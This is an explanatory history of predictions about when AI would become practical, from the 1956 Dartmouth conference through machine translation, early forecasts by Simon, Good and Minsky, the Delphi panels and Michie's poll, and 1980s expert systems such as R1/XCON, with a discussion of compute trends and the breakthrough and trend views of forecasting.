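# Predictions of when AI will become practical: futurists, engineers and the record since 1956

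## What practical AI means and who predicts it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do work that takes intelligence when people do it, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or proving a theorem. Historians usually date the field from a summer conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, and forecasts of its success are about as old as the field. The forecasters include people who built the machines and people who only wrote about the future of technology, and the writers have often given earlier dates than the builders. In the past few years, the heads of AI companies have given some of the earliest dates.

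Checking these forecasts against events is harder than it sounds, because people who say that AI has arrived, or soon will, may mean any of five things:

- *demonstration*: a machine has done the task at least once, in front of witnesses;
- *practical AI*: the machine is reliable and cheap enough that people use it for real work;
- *wide adoption*: a large share of the people who could use it do;
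- *human-level AI*: machines match people at all tasks, not only the one on show;
- *replacement of all labor*: machines do every job better and more cheaply than people.

### Machine translation and its several arrivals

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences and a computer printed them in English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a system with 250 word stems and endings and six rules. The stem "ugl-", for instance, can mean coal or angle, so the dictionary stored both, and a number attached to the ending determined which one the machine printed. Staff at IBM and Georgetown University had picked the sixty-odd sentences beforehand, most of them about organic chemistry.

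Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, reportedly said that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might translate important kinds of text in several languages. A newspaper also credited Dostert with the projection that 100 rules would handle 20,000 words. Six rules for 250 words is one rule for about 42 words. The projection needed each rule to cover 200, and nothing in the demonstration tested whether rules would stretch that far. (Hutchins cautions that nobody knows how exactly the papers quoted Dostert.)

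Practical AI translation took another 23 years to arrive, and then only for one kind of text. From May 25, 1977, a system named METEO translated Canadian weather forecasts from English into French around the clock. *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982) reports that the government's weather translators had 18,000 words to deliver each day. They gave about 11,000 of them to METEO, which translated some 80% without human help, for about three Canadian cents a word in computing costs. Thouin worked for the company that finished the system, so the figures are not independent, but they describe daily service rather than a demonstration. The narrow subject helped, since forecasts repeat a small vocabulary in telegraphic style. It also helped that METEO sent sentences that were ambiguous or contained unknown words to a human translator instead of guessing.

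Machine translation became widely used only with the web. Google launched Translate in 2006, and by April 2026 more than a billion people a month were using the company's translation tools, according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026). Yao, a Google vice president, puts the volume at around a trillion words a month. At that rate the tools translate METEO's yearly output in under ten seconds. TheAI became "widely" used at some point between 2006 and 2026, but the exact year depends on the threshold chosen.

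Whether machine translation has reached human level depends on whether the standard is average quality or reliability on difficult cases. At an international competition in 2025, professional annotators judged translations in 15 language pairs, with many of the texts chosen for difficulty. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the human translation made the top group in only six of the 15 pairs, but that the best systems still had trouble with nonstandard input, specialist terms and grammatical gender in certain languages. These results also cover only one task, while human-level AI means every task.

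Translation software has not eliminated the profession either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* counts about 73,900 jobs in the United States in 2025 and projects 75,400 for 2035, on the grounds that computers cannot yet match a human translator's work in most cases. This seems to conflict with the competition results. Part of the explanation is that the count includes people who interpret speech and sign language in courts and hospitals, and that translators now spend some of their time correcting machine output.

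Somebody who predicted in 1950 that machines would translate "within thirty years" was therefore right about demonstrations and weather bulletins, and wrong about everything else on the list. Forecasts about AI as a whole have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and RAND staff checked, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed and when it affects society. According to the report, a computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. AGI roughly means AI at or above human level across most intellectual work, but the report lists eight definitions in use, and the choice among them can change a predicted date by decades.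 In one survey of AI researchers, the median dates for machines that beat people at every task and for machines that could do every job were 69 years apart.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

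### Who makes the forecasts

In this report, a *futurist* is someone who forecasts technology in public but whose main work is not building AI systems. A *practitioner* is a researcher or engineer who builds AI systems or the machines they run on. *Lab leaders* are the heads and founders of the companies that develop the most capable models. *Superforecasters* are people whose past forecasts were scored and proved unusually accurate; most are not AI specialists. Members of the *public* use the products and hold the jobs in question.

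One person can fill two of these roles. Hans Moravec built mobile robots and also wrote *Mind Children* (1988), a book about machines overtaking people. His predicted dates were early, so classing him as a practitioner makes builders look bolder, while classing him as a futurist widens the gap between the groups. Dario Amodei co-wrote a widely used 2020 paper on how language models improve with size and later, as chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026.

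Each group has some advantage in forecasting and some reason its forecasts may be wrong. Practitioners know where the systems fail, but people who expect a field to succeed are more likely to enter it. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that comes from who chooses to join a field, answer a survey or publish a forecast. Lab leaders see results before anyone else does, but they also raise and spend money based on what they expect. Sarma and colleagues warn that corporate forecasts and corporate investment can reinforce each other without either being independent evidence. Superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and their skill at those may not carry over to an event without precedent.

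The historical record has its own selection effect. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, examined a widely used collection of individual predictions and found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. An average over such a collection describes those groups better than experts or futurists in general.

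More recent efforts put the same questions to several groups at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a panel that answers new questions every month. In its spring 2026 round, both AI experts and superforecasters expected a larger impact from AI than they had nine months before. Identical wording makes it possible to measure an *expectation gap*, the difference between the dates that two groups give for the same achievement. (The term also covers the difference between what people expected and what was later measured.) If a futurist was thinking of a demonstration and an engineer of a dependable product, the difference between their dates is weak evidence of which one was more optimistic.

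### Compute, data, algorithms and doubling time

Most modern AI systems learn from examples. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, until the model's outputs fit the examples well. Training has three main ingredients, and many forecasts depend on how fast each one grows.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks such figures, estimates that training Grok 4, a model released in 2025, took about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The IBM computer in the 1954 demonstration could do 2,000 multiplications a second, so it would have needed roughly eight million billion years to do that many operations.

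*Training data* are the examples a model learns from, which for a language model are mostly text that people have written. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that gives the same result with less compute or less data. It multiplies the effect of the other inputs. If a company quadruples its compute and its researchers also halve the compute a given result requires, the company can train as though it had eight times its original compute.

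*Doubling time* is how long a growing quantity takes to double. Take a quantity that doubles every six months. Five years contain ten six-month periods, so it doubles ten times:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024

A quantity that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years. Growth over a period *t* with doubling time *T* is 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>. Six months is a realistic doubling time for training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) gives growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010 for notable models, which is a doubling roughly every six months, and most of it comes from higher spending. For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives five times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Over five years, that slightly shorter doubling time yields growth of about 3,000 times, three times the result for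 six months.

Forecasters also run the calculation backwards, starting from the compute a goal requires. If a goal needs a thousand times today's compute, and compute doubles every six months, the goal is five years off. If it actually needs a million times today's compute, that adds only five more years. With a doubling time of two years, the same mistake adds twenty. The faster compute grows, the less an error in the estimated requirement shifts the forecast date, so long as the growth continues.

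### Two arguments about whether anyone can give a date

Whether such arithmetic can date the arrival of AI is an old dispute. People who hold the *breakthrough view* reason like this:

1. Present methods lack something that the goal requires.
2. More compute and more data will not supply it.
3. So somebody must first have a new scientific insight.
4. Nobody can say when an insight will come.
5. Therefore nobody can date the goal by continuing present trends.

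In 1977 John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, said that the work ahead needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and would take "five to 500 years", as Muehlhauser recounts. Ideas about which breakthroughs are needed have changed since then. Yann LeCun, a practitioner and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, argues that today's language models lack an internal model of how the world works, grounding in the senses, and the ability to plan.

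People who hold the *trend view* start from measurements:

1. The inputs to AI grow at regular rates.
2. The abilities of AI systems have risen as those inputs grew.
3. Therefore a forecaster who continues both lines can estimate when a given ability will arrive.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* applies this reasoning to the inputs, recommending past growth of four to five times a year as the baseline for the future, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups. This method is called *trend extrapolation*. To get from the two premises to a date, a forecaster must also assume, often without saying so, that the trends will continue until they reach the goal and that the forecaster knows where along them the goal lies. Some well-known models place the goal at the point where a computer matches the calculating power of a human brain. Sarma and colleagues note that the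 step from that much compute to general intelligence is assumed and that nobody has demonstrated it.

The two camps disagree most directly about whether anyone can predict when insights will come. Algorithmic progress consists of a great many insights, and a forecaster can measure their average pace without being able to date any single one. A defender of the breakthrough view can answer that a steady supply of small improvements doesn't help predict when the one large missing idea will arrive. AI systems might also find that idea themselves, but according to the strongest form of the breakthrough view they cannot, because inventing a new approach takes the ability they lack.

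Either argument can look better, depending on the goal. METEO's builders did not need a new theory of intelligence to put the translation of weather forecasts into daily service. A person can consistently believe that human-level AI needs a breakthrough and that practical AI for a particular job is a year away.

A model that gained the supposedly missing ability from more compute and data, with no change in method, would count against the breakthrough view. The skeptic has to name the ability beforehand, because otherwise he or she can always point to another one. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether training runs that cost $10 billion or more produce models that can handle unfamiliar kinds of problem, cause and effect, and long, multi-step tasks. Better scores on familiar tests would do little to settle the question, because both camps expect them.

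Each premise of the trend view can be challenged. Its inputs could stop growing regularly because money, chips or text run short. Sarma and colleagues cite one estimate that language models will use up the stock of good public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Growth rates can also change well before anything runs out. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity that new AI chips add each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Or the inputs could keep growing while performance on unfamiliar problems levels off, in which case growth in inputs would no longer predict growth in ability.

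Some evidence is hard to assign to either side. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which are trained to work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since then, Epoch AI's index of the most capable models has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without that training. A believer in trends can class the change as ordinary algorithmic progress, while a believer in breakthroughs can call it a new idea whose timing could not have been predicted from growth in compute. Both can claim the jump as support unless they agree in advance on what counts as a new method.

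## 1956–1973: The founders' dates and the engineers' doubts

The best-known early forecast of AI comes from a speech that Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, gave at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. He predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon and his research partner, Allen Newell, shared credit for the talk's content and published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They also predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics took seriously, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

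Both men built AI programs, so these very early dates came from practitioners. In 1968 the best chess programs still played well below master level, according to AGIRecord, an anonymous online list of old AI forecasts. No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997, forty years after Simon predicted it would happen within ten.

Chess mattered to early researchers because many of them treated it as a stand-in for intelligence in general. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that whoever understood great chess playing would also understand the core of human thought. People who knew the game well were harder to impress. One player, whose recollections appear in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, had read the papers on Newell and Simon's chess program and laughed at the forecast, "because I knew too much about chess". (The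 player was writing long afterwards, and misdated the speech to 1956.)

Simon also said that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) treats the whole talk as a forecast for the next ten years or so, but Muehlhauser points out that Simon gave no timeline for this general claim. Muehlhauser's reading is closer to the wording, though it leaves no date against which to score the prediction. When a computer scientist wrote to ask for the source of the chess forecast, Simon (1998) advised him to read the entire article.

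That advice applies even more to Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". People still quote it as a prediction that human work would end. In the original, the sentence begins with "technologically", and the next begins with "economically" and lists jobs that people would keep.

Simon reasoned from *comparative advantage*, the principle that each worker or machine should do the job where its lead over the others is largest. Suppose a machine can do the payroll work of a hundred clerks or the digging of two laborers on rough ground. A company with one machine will use it for payroll, where it saves a hundred wages instead of two, and will keep hiring people to dig even though the machine digs better. This argument depends on machines being scarce. If a second machine cost less than two laborers' wages, the diggers would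 lose their jobs too.

Simon expected people to keep work in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, as well as some problem solving that nobody had reduced to a procedure and services provided face to face. *What have computers to do with management?*, a RAND paper from the year before (1959), argued similarly that once programmers had solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend more on economics than on feasibility. Simon's technological forecast was wrong, since machines in 1980 could not do all the work that people can. But he did not predict a world without jobs, and people did largely keep the kinds of work he listed.

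### Good's receding date

I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, and so more of a futurist than Simon, published four forecasts in eleven years.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | a "really useful artificial brain" | about 1979 | 20 |
| 1962 | machines that redesign themselves and set off an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | more likely than not by 2000 | up to 35 |
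| 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine | about 1994, give or take ten years | 24 |

The first forecast was 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. The estimate was conditional on the predicted event happening within a century, which Good thought likely.

Good (1962) explained the second date. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about the last million were in human form, so he expected the hard part to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would cost many times more, and one equal to the baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one. Good put the cost at 10<sup>8.7</sup> dollars, about $500 million, with an error of 1.0 in the exponent, or a range of $50 million to $5 billion.

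The argument is weak where it assumes that engineers can cheaply reproduce a stage that evolution completed quickly. Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his predicted date from 1978 to 1994, an average of two years for every year that passed.

### Minsky and the quotation in *Life*

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, was vaguer about dates. In 1961, at 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime"; he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that meant the 1990s.

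Writers on AI more often quote a much bolder prediction by Minsky. In a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a mobile robot in California, Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Darrach wrote that other researchers found this a little wishful and asked for fifteen years.

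Muehlhauser collected reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky denied it as soon as it appeared, wrote a long rebuttal, and called it "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that the team had never demonstrated the robot for him. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely navigate a straight corridor. Minsky may still have said something similar. He later recalled believing that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record of him saying so dates from 1981. His own sentence from 1967 is better evidence of what he expected.

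In the same article, Darrach wrote that most of those who dismissed talk of independent machine minds were engineers who worked mainly on computer hardware. The article is too careless to be good evidence for this either. A public discussion at MIT nine years earlier is a better source, because the participants' words survive.

### Pierce and Shannon at MIT, 1961

MIT marked its centennial in the spring of 1961 with a series of lectures on computers, which Greenberger (1962) edited as *Management and the computer of the future*. One speaker, John Pierce, executive director of research at Bell Labs, began by saying that he was no expert on computers, then described what AI programs of the day could not do.

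John McCarthy, speaking from the floor, granted that Pierce was right about present uses of computers but called his general picture "almost completely false" because it was static. It described computers as they were and, in some cases, practices that were already obsolete. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and disputed McCarthy's points one after another.

Minsky then said that the IBM 704 was solving problems about ten times as difficult as those it had solved in 1958 or 1959. The computer was the same model, so the gain must have come largely from better programs. This was an early argument from algorithmic progress. Minsky was ready to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. He doubted that a 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a human in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible.

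"These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked. "Will I live so long?" He added that people enjoy talking about the future because nobody can prove that the things they describe will not happen. His objection held whether or not Minsky was right, because a bet with no deadline cannot be lost and gives a listener little idea of when to expect anything. A 2015 Samsung phone could calculate 2.9 million times as fast as the 704, according to a figure Muehlhauser cites, but nobody had found a program that gave such a phone general intelligence.

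Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth conference, took a position between the two camps. He described a chart on which his friend Ed Moore, a mathematician, had arranged computer scientists by opinion. Those who saw computers as glorified slide rules were on the far right, and those who thought computers were already close to thinking were on the far left. Moore had put Shannon "a little left of center", and Shannon put Pierce almost exactly at the center.

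Shannon accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain, if a brain is a machine. But he cautioned that a machine imitating another usually runs far more slowly than the original, and that somebody must first describe the original exactly, which nobody could do for the brain. Ordinary human skills were also hard to describe. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT, quoted in *Will the computer outwit man* (Burck, 1964), observed that people who recognize a pattern often do not know how they do it. A programmer who has to write down the rule therefore has no description to work from.

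For this reason Shannon suspected that translation and pattern recognition would need a different type of computer, in which large groups of components perform each function together and no single component has a simple job. Inventing one might take "very penetrating insights". This is an early form of the breakthrough view. Shannon believed in the goal and expected suitable hardware within about a decade. In 1963 he forecast remarkable advances from rule-of-thumb programs within ten or twenty years, but no spectacular results from simulated nerve networks in that time without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

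Shannon's caution about dates held up well. His description of the machine he thought was missing also resembles modern neural networks, which combine millions or billions of numbers to produce each answer. He was less right about the need for a new type of computer, because these networks run as programs on digital chips.

### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed case against the early forecasts in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 paper for RAND. He argued that research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had in each case succeeded quickly on simple tasks and then stalled. Researchers counted the early successes as first steps toward intelligence, which Dreyfus compared to counting a climb up a tree as progress toward the moon.

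He thought progress had stalled because the programs of the time worked through explicit possibilities according to rules. A strong chess player senses that one part of the board matters before calculating any moves, and a reader takes the right meaning of an ambiguous word from context without listing the wrong ones. If people do not solve hard problems by searching through lists, longer lists and faster searches will not reproduce what they do.

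Some historians of AI describe Dreyfus as badly misinformed, and others as largely correct. Muehlhauser expected to side with the first group, but after reading the 1965 paper, with the advantage of hindsight, he thought its criticisms were mostly right and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly answered the paper, and often misstated its claims when they did. He faults Dreyfus for often writing that a task was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Digital computers now translate and recognize images, so the broader claim was wrong, but they do it by learning from examples instead of following the hand-written rules that Dreyfus was right to doubt.

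### What RAND's panels and Michie's respondents expected

Each of these people gave an individual opinion. Olaf Helmer of RAND developed the Delphi method to improve on what Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* calls the "haphazard intuitive gambles" of isolated futurists. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons for dissent, and then answer again. They never meet, so nobody can sway the others by eloquence or rank.

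*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a trial with six panels and four rounds of questions. The 82 participants included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists and five writers. The science fiction authors Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke took part.

The panel on automation first considered when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. At least a quarter of the answers were "never". The organizers then asked about something easier to check, a machine that could score above 150 on a standard IQ test printed in English, possibly with diagrams. In the last round the median date was 1990, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1984 to 2000. The new wording probably explains much of the change in answers, but the group of respondents had also changed, with 10 questionnaires returned in the second round and 19 in the fourth.

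The narrow range shows that experts can agree closely and still be wrong. Across the study, the middle half of the answers typically spanned about as many years as remained until the median date. The median date for the IQ machine was 26 years away, but the middle half of the answers spanned only 16 years. Gordon and Helmer also found that the date by which participants felt 90% confident was typically 1.8 times as far off as the date by which they saw an even chance. By that ratio, an even chance by 1990 implies 90% confidence by about 2011, but no computer could pass the panel's test even then.

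The study lists its other automation forecasts in order of date, and the dates of some entries fix the rest within a few years. For the period between 1974 and 1979, the panel expected:

- direct links from stores to banks, to check credit and record sales;
- translation programs with correct grammar;
- office automation that displaced a quarter of the work force.

The panel expected that between 1979 and 1990 computers would begin to interpret medical symptoms and robots would come into widespread use for collecting refuse and doing housework. Stores did start to check credit electronically in the 1970s. Some translation programs went into daily use in that decade, but none produced reliably correct grammar on general text, and the household robots did not arrive. The panel's predictions were most accurate for tasks that involved moving records, and least accurate for those that required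 a machine to understand language or work in a cluttered room. Simon had expected work in similarly rough surroundings to be left to people.

At least one of the participants' forecasts was too late rather than too early. They expected the world's population to reach 8 billion around 2100, but it had reached 7.8 billion by 2020, as Bauman notes in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*. One participant rejected the whole exercise because the future depends on "discoveries as yet unmade". Gordon and Helmer conceded much of this. They said their method could narrow down the dates of developments that people already foresaw, but could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs.

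Eight years later Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, put the question of human-level AI to specialists. Michie's 1972 poll reached 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. He asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| more than 50 years | 42% |

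(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents instead of 67 and gives the median answer as 50 years, or 2022. That is longer than the 30 to 40 years in most later surveys. The poll seems to have offered only five answers, so someone who expected 35 years may have had to choose 50.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in early AI thought success was twenty years away. That idea comes from published quotations, and few people publish a forecast to say that nothing will happen soon. Grace found only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in a well-known collection, far fewer than Michie gathered in one poll. Most early papers on AI gave no date. However, Michie's respondents had seen sixteen years of slow progress since Dartmouth, and they might have answered differently in 1960. The 59% who expected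 human-level AI within 50 years predicted it too early, but the other 42% could still be right.

### The translation and Lighthill reports

In 1966, before Michie's poll, a National Academy of Sciences advisory committee chaired by John Pierce reported on machine translation. Twelve years had passed since the Georgetown-IBM demonstration and Dostert's estimate of "five, perhaps three" years. The committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the United States government then canceled all its funding for translation projects.

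The committee had asked about practical AI rather than another demonstration. Shannon had seen the difficulty in 1963. He thought a reader might get the general idea from a machine's translation, but first-rate translation would require the computer to have some notion of what the words meant. He called this step "a rather formidable one".

Then, in 1969, Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published a book that proved limits on what simple neural networks could do. Funding for neural networks, the approach closest to the machine Shannon had imagined, soon fell to almost nothing.

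In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. One of his main criticisms concerned the *combinatorial explosion*, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem gets longer. If a program has ten choices at each step, a problem of five steps has 100,000 possible paths, and a problem of ten steps has 10 billion. A computer ten times as fast can look only one step further in the same time. A program could therefore do well in a demonstration and be useless on a slightly larger problem, unless it could ignore nearly all the paths. The British government relied on the report when it ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

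Opinion turned later in some places than in others. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, arrived at MIT as a freshman in 1974, found its AI laboratory growing very rapidly, and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. When he joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, its researchers were struggling to make the methods behind their simple demonstrations work on larger problems.

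## 1974–1990: Waiting for a breakthrough while expert systems are sold

In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that researchers would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. In *Machinery of the Mind*, Johnson (1984) reports him later saying that a decade often passed between steps in the field, and that humanlike machines might take "a hundred years of hard work".

Few researchers of the time published a date for human-level AI. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992. Two came from Hans Moravec, who thought AI mainly lacked computing power.

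### McCarthy's five to 500 years

John McCarthy gave the best-known reason for not naming a date. When he gave his range of five to 500 years in 1977, he told the reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He meant that a huge engineering project would achieve little until somebody had the right ideas. The figures were a joke. Another version, which Guillén Torres dates to 1978 in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, adds two Maxwells and five Faradays.

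McCarthy was serious about the range, which he had been giving since at least 1972. He told Johnson that somebody might have a brilliant idea any day, and that the field might need only one Einstein. But he thought it more likely that AI resembled genetics, which took about a century to get from Mendel's peas to the structure of DNA. McCarthy (1978) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft encyclopedia article, that no existing program had any general view of the world, or of actions and events. Until a breakthrough supplied one, he considered human-level intelligence "far off" except in narrow domains.

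McCarthy's forecast of five to 500 years, counted from 1977, covers 1982 to 2477. It would be wrong only if human-level AI arrived before 1982 or had not arrived by 2477, and no one who heard the forecast will live to check the later date.

McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years also leaves open how likely he thought an early date was. If every year in it is equally likely, the chance reaches 50% around 2230. If each doubling of the wait is equally likely, so that 5 to 10 years has the same chance as 250 to 500, the chance reaches 50% after √(5 × 500) = 50 years, in 2027. Two people could therefore accept his range and still differ by two centuries on the 50% date. John Pierce had complained in 1961 about bets with no deadline, and a deadline five centuries away is not much better. Still, anyone who holds the breakthrough view cannot honestly give a narrow range.

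### How an expert system works

Meanwhile, companies began to buy a kind of AI that did not need the missing insight. An *expert system* is a program that imitates a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. It has a list of if-then rules, which programmers collect by interviewing specialists, and a second program that repeatedly checks which rules apply. Here is an invented example, for checking orders at a computer manufacturer:

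1. If the order has a disk drive but no controller to run it, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.
3. If a controller has no slot and some cabinet has room, put the controller there.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and a computer that fills its cabinet. At first only rule 1 applies, so the system adds a controller. The controller has no slot and the cabinet is full, so rule 2 applies and the system adds a second cabinet. Rule 3 then applies, and the system puts the controller in the new cabinet. After that no rule applies, so the system stops. The order of the steps follows from the conditions in the rules, so nobody had to write it down in advance.

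Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used a much larger system of this kind, called R1 and later XCON. A typical order for one of its VAX computers involved about 90 components, and customers often left out something essential. John McDermott built the system at Carnegie-Mellon University and describes the process in *R1* (1980). He spent five or six days learning the basics of the job, studied two manuals and wrote a first version that could handle simple orders. Then he asked Digital's specialists to point out its mistakes, and corrected or split the rules responsible. By June 1980 the system had 772 rules.

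In a test in late 1979, six experts spent one to two hours checking each of 50 orders and found 12 errors in R1's knowledge. After corrections, R1 handled all 50 properly, though this is weak evidence because the same orders had exposed the errors. R1 then went into daily service. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*.

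R1 was practical AI by either estimate of its savings. A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes puts them at an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, while Middlesex University gives $25 million. The higher figure seems to have come from Digital itself, since a University of Auckland account attributes it to the company. That account adds that the system cost many millions to develop.

The chemical company DuPont instead built many small systems. According to the same textbook, by 1988 the company had 100 in use and 500 in development, and was saving about $10 million a year, or about $100,000 for each system in use. DuPont's head of AI, Ed Mahler, gave a higher count of 200 in Time's *Technology* and expected 2,000 by 1990.

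Other people at the time saw far fewer successes. At a 1984 conference, a listener asked for examples other than R1 and said he couldn't see any. John McDermott named several, but he didn't know how much companies used most of them or what they saved. As late as May 1987, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, called their program one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to become operational. Perhaps they meant large systems, while DuPont was counting small advisory programs that one department might use.

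### Why the rules were costly and brittle

Expert systems needed continual maintenance. Stephen Polit, a Digital employee, says in *R1 And Beyond* that this was probably their largest cost. Digital's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie-Mellon before they could maintain R1 themselves. The company later set up a training program for maintainers, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

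The work grew with the system. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that after seven years the system had 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. New products required new rules, and each rule could affect others. In the invented example, suppose the company starts to sell a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 would then add a second, useless controller, and rule 2 might add a cabinet to hold it. This mistake is easy to find among three rules, but finding such mistakes among thousands was hard enough that Digital developed a new programming language for the system's successor.

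The same example shows why expert systems failed outside their rules. The program treats the order with the new drive as routine because it meets rule 1's conditions. The weather translation system METEO passed sentences with unknown words to a person, but an expert system had no general way to detect that a case was outside its knowledge.

Medical systems had this weakness too. Mycin, a Stanford program that advised doctors on blood infections, had rules linking the site of an infection to the likely bacteria but, as Johnson points out, no model of the human body. Adding more rules could not easily fill such gaps. A program with the rule that all birds can fly needs exceptions for birds with broken wings, newborn birds, birds in small boxes and dead birds. After almost thirty years of work, McCarthy was still trying to develop a new form of logic that could cover such cases with perhaps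 ten thousand general statements.

### Old techniques on cheaper computers

In 1984 Minsky and Schank, a Yale researcher who worked on getting computers to understand language, argued that expert systems were not much of an advance. According to a *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, they said the systems relied largely on 20-year-old programming techniques, which had become practical only because computing power was cheaper. They thought really significant advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming.

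This argument gives considerable support to forecasts based on hardware. If Minsky and Schank were right, the main techniques already existed in about 1964, and businesses spent the next two decades waiting for cheaper computers. Someone who followed the price of computing could then have estimated when such programs would become profitable without predicting any new ideas. The breakthrough view might still be correct about human-level AI, but it would be a poor guide to when AI becomes useful.

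Mahler's experience supports them, since he attributed the rapid growth at DuPont to the technology becoming affordable. Computer chess supports them too. In 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open by examining hundreds of thousands of positions before each move. McCarthy thought this was less impressive than it looked because the program ran on an extremely fast computer. He wrote that champion-level play "without excessive computation" would require new ideas. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion with an enormous amount of computation.

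R1 fits their account less well. Digital had repeatedly tried and failed to automate order checking, so the method must have mattered as well as the price of computers. B. Chandrasekaran, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, argued in 1984 that the field had made a real break with its past when it recognized how much a program's abilities depend on specific knowledge. Cheaper computers were probably necessary for expert systems but not sufficient.

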